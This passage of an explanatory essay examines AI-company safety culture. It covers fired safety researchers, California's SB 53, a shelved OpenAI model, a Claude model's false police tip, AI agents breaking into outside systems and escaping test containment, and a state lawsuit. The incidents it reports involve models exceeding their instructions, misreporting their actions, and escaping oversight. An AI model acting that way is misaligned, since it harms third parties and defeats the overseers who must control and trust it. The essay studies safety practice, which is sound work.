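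Trial and error resembles the sequence that Vaughan described, but a company that is learning fixes a fault before continuing, while one that is normalizing deviance decides the fault is tolerable because nothing terrible happened last time. Robinson's complaint applies even to a company that fixes the faults it finds, since a sufficiently capable system might do great harm the first time it fails.

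### Three dismissals and what the law protects

At about the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers said it had punished them for being outspoken about safety.

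In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues deny leaking to the press. They say two of them had shared information with outside safety organizations as part of their jobs, under rules the company was still working out. They say the third accidentally opened a sensitive email because she still had access to an executive's inbox, and that she reported it within minutes. They also say that, before the firings, staff could disagree openly and raise concerns.

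Outsiders can't tell whose account is right. The letter's claim about the effect on colleagues is plausible either way, because people who don't know which conversations could get them fired will have fewer of them. But the writers have an interest in making that claim, and evidence for it, such as a fall in the number of concerns reported, would have to come from those who stayed.

California strengthened its law on reporting in January 2026, when the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. The act bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in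 a single incident. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them every month on its response.

The protection has gaps that matter here:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and stumbles on a danger may not qualify, although an older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking.
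- It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. Talking to an independent testing group isn't on that list, so it might not have helped the three researchers even if they had been warning of a catastrophe.
- Most harm is too small to count. An employee who objected to face-recognition software that leads to wrongful arrests would have to rely on other laws.

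SB 53 therefore addresses some of the concerns in the 2024 letter, since it protects warnings about some risks even when no other law is broken. But it mainly protects people whose jobs already involve safety.

### A canceled release

CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and give an inaccurate account of what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

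OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of a new model is the clearest recent example of a company doing all three tasks. Researchers noticed a fault and reported it, and people with authority gave up the product because of it, even though the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

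OpenAI's reasons for acting are much harder to determine. California's attorney general had announced an investigation of the company that same month, and its agents had attacked another company in July. A model that misled users would also have been a poor product. Concern for the public, fear of regulators and commercial sense all favored the same decision, so the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do when those motives conflict.

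### A false tip to the police

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on October 9, 2026 about unintended actions that Claude had taken during tests and internal use. In one test, a Claude model was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description.

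Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. Whoever wrote those instructions had thought about harm, but a detective or a victim's relative would probably also have thought of the harm a false tip could do.

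The model submitted the tip on July 18, and police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The website had marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

That criticism is reasonable, but Anthropic was either slow to notice the tip, if it found it in early October, or slow to report it, if it found it in August. An earlier case suggests that noticing is at least part of the problem. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside computer systems. The search found three cases but missed a fourth, from January, which was discovered in August while staff were preparing transcripts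 for outside evaluators. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the October cases as having "minimal real-world impact." Taken alone, that phrase could be the start of normalization, since NASA also reasoned that past erosion had done no harm. But Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that, after the earlier break-ins, the company had also built a tool that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. What Anthropic requires before it restores internet access will be stronger evidence of whether it is avoiding normalization.

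### California's case against OpenAI

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack, in which hundreds of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face over about two and a half days. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." The state has yet to prove these allegations, and a plaintiff has an incentive to describe an accident as the predictable result of a company's culture.

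The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. Ignoring the signs would suggest a very different culture from missing them. Engineers who missed them may have lacked the tools or time to look, while engineers who saw them and carried on were disengaged, overruled or used to such things. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which makes it plausible that the company missed the attack itself, but it could still have ignored the earlier signs. The internal messages from those weeks would be better evidence than anything made public so far.

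Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The company may have judged the rest too minor to publish, but other companies could have learned from them.

California claims that OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain its models. If the company reviewed each loss of control and then raised the number it considered acceptable, that would be the mechanism Vaughan described. The number of incidents alone doesn't show this, because the company might have fixed a different fault each time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered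 changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson says the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

The lawsuit could also change incentives. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI would hardly notice. But a court might count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests models or to surrender profits would also cost it far more.

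### Why cases can't show how common a culture is

Each of these cases became public because something went wrong, someone complained or a company chose to disclose it. The news doesn't cover uneventful months at careful companies or dangers that careless companies never notice.

Counting published incidents can make the better company look worse. Suppose one company has 10 incidents, detects 8 and publishes all 8, while another has 40, detects 10 and publishes 4. The first company has published twice as many incidents as the second, although it had only a quarter as many.

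In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson found that hospital units with better leadership and teamwork had more recorded medication errors, apparently because their staff were more willing to report them. Anthropic's long list of unintended actions could similarly mean that the company is careless or that it is unusually open.

Letters and resignations both underrepresent staff who are content or afraid. A confidential survey that nearly all staff answered would be much more informative. The inspector general of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has surveyed the agency's employees on safety culture every few years since the late 1990s. The surveys of AI researchers include too few people from the leading companies to serve the same purpose.

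### What AI companies could do

The table lists six practices and the premise each one addresses. "Moderate" support means a study with a comparison group, or more than one independent investigation, favors the practice. "Weak" means the evidence is mostly interviews, self-reports or single cases.

| Practice | Premise it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Teach short ethics modules inside technical training | Education or work lowers concern | Moderate for students' interest and confidence |
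| Give the same modules to new AI staff, using the company's own products | The decline extends to AI developers | Weak, because the evidence comes from students |
| Teach staff what to report and to whom, and test whether they know | Lower concern changes conduct | Weak |
| Protect people who report, and state which outside contacts are allowed | Lower concern changes conduct | Weak |
| Make anyone who wants to release a model show that it is safe, and let an independent group stop them | Conduct changes safety | Moderate, from accident investigations |
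| Set limits before testing and record every exception | Conduct changes safety | Weak |

Companies should prioritize practices that change who makes decisions. These practices would help even if engineering never made anyone care less, because engineers who care still need someone to act on their warnings. The Challenger and Columbia investigations both found that engineers had to prove there was a danger, and the Columbia board recommended a separate authority to correct this. Nobody has tested such an authority in a controlled trial, and it could fail if the managers its members overrule also control their promotions. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review applies a similar principle by withholding funding until a review ends, though only a few researchers could name a specific change it had caused.

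Aviation has a longer record of protecting people who report problems. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system that has collected well over a million reports of hazards and mistakes. Pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations can usually avoid a penalty. This shows that people will report a great deal when it is safe, but it doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented. AI companies could at least tell staff in writing what they may discuss with outside evaluators, which is one of the things the three fired researchers asked OpenAI to do.

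Written limits are the most direct defense against the normalization of deviance. A company might decide in advance to stop testing if its agents escape more than once in 10,000 runs. If managers later want to allow five escapes, they should have to sign a record explaining why, and "the earlier escapes did no harm" should not count as a reason.
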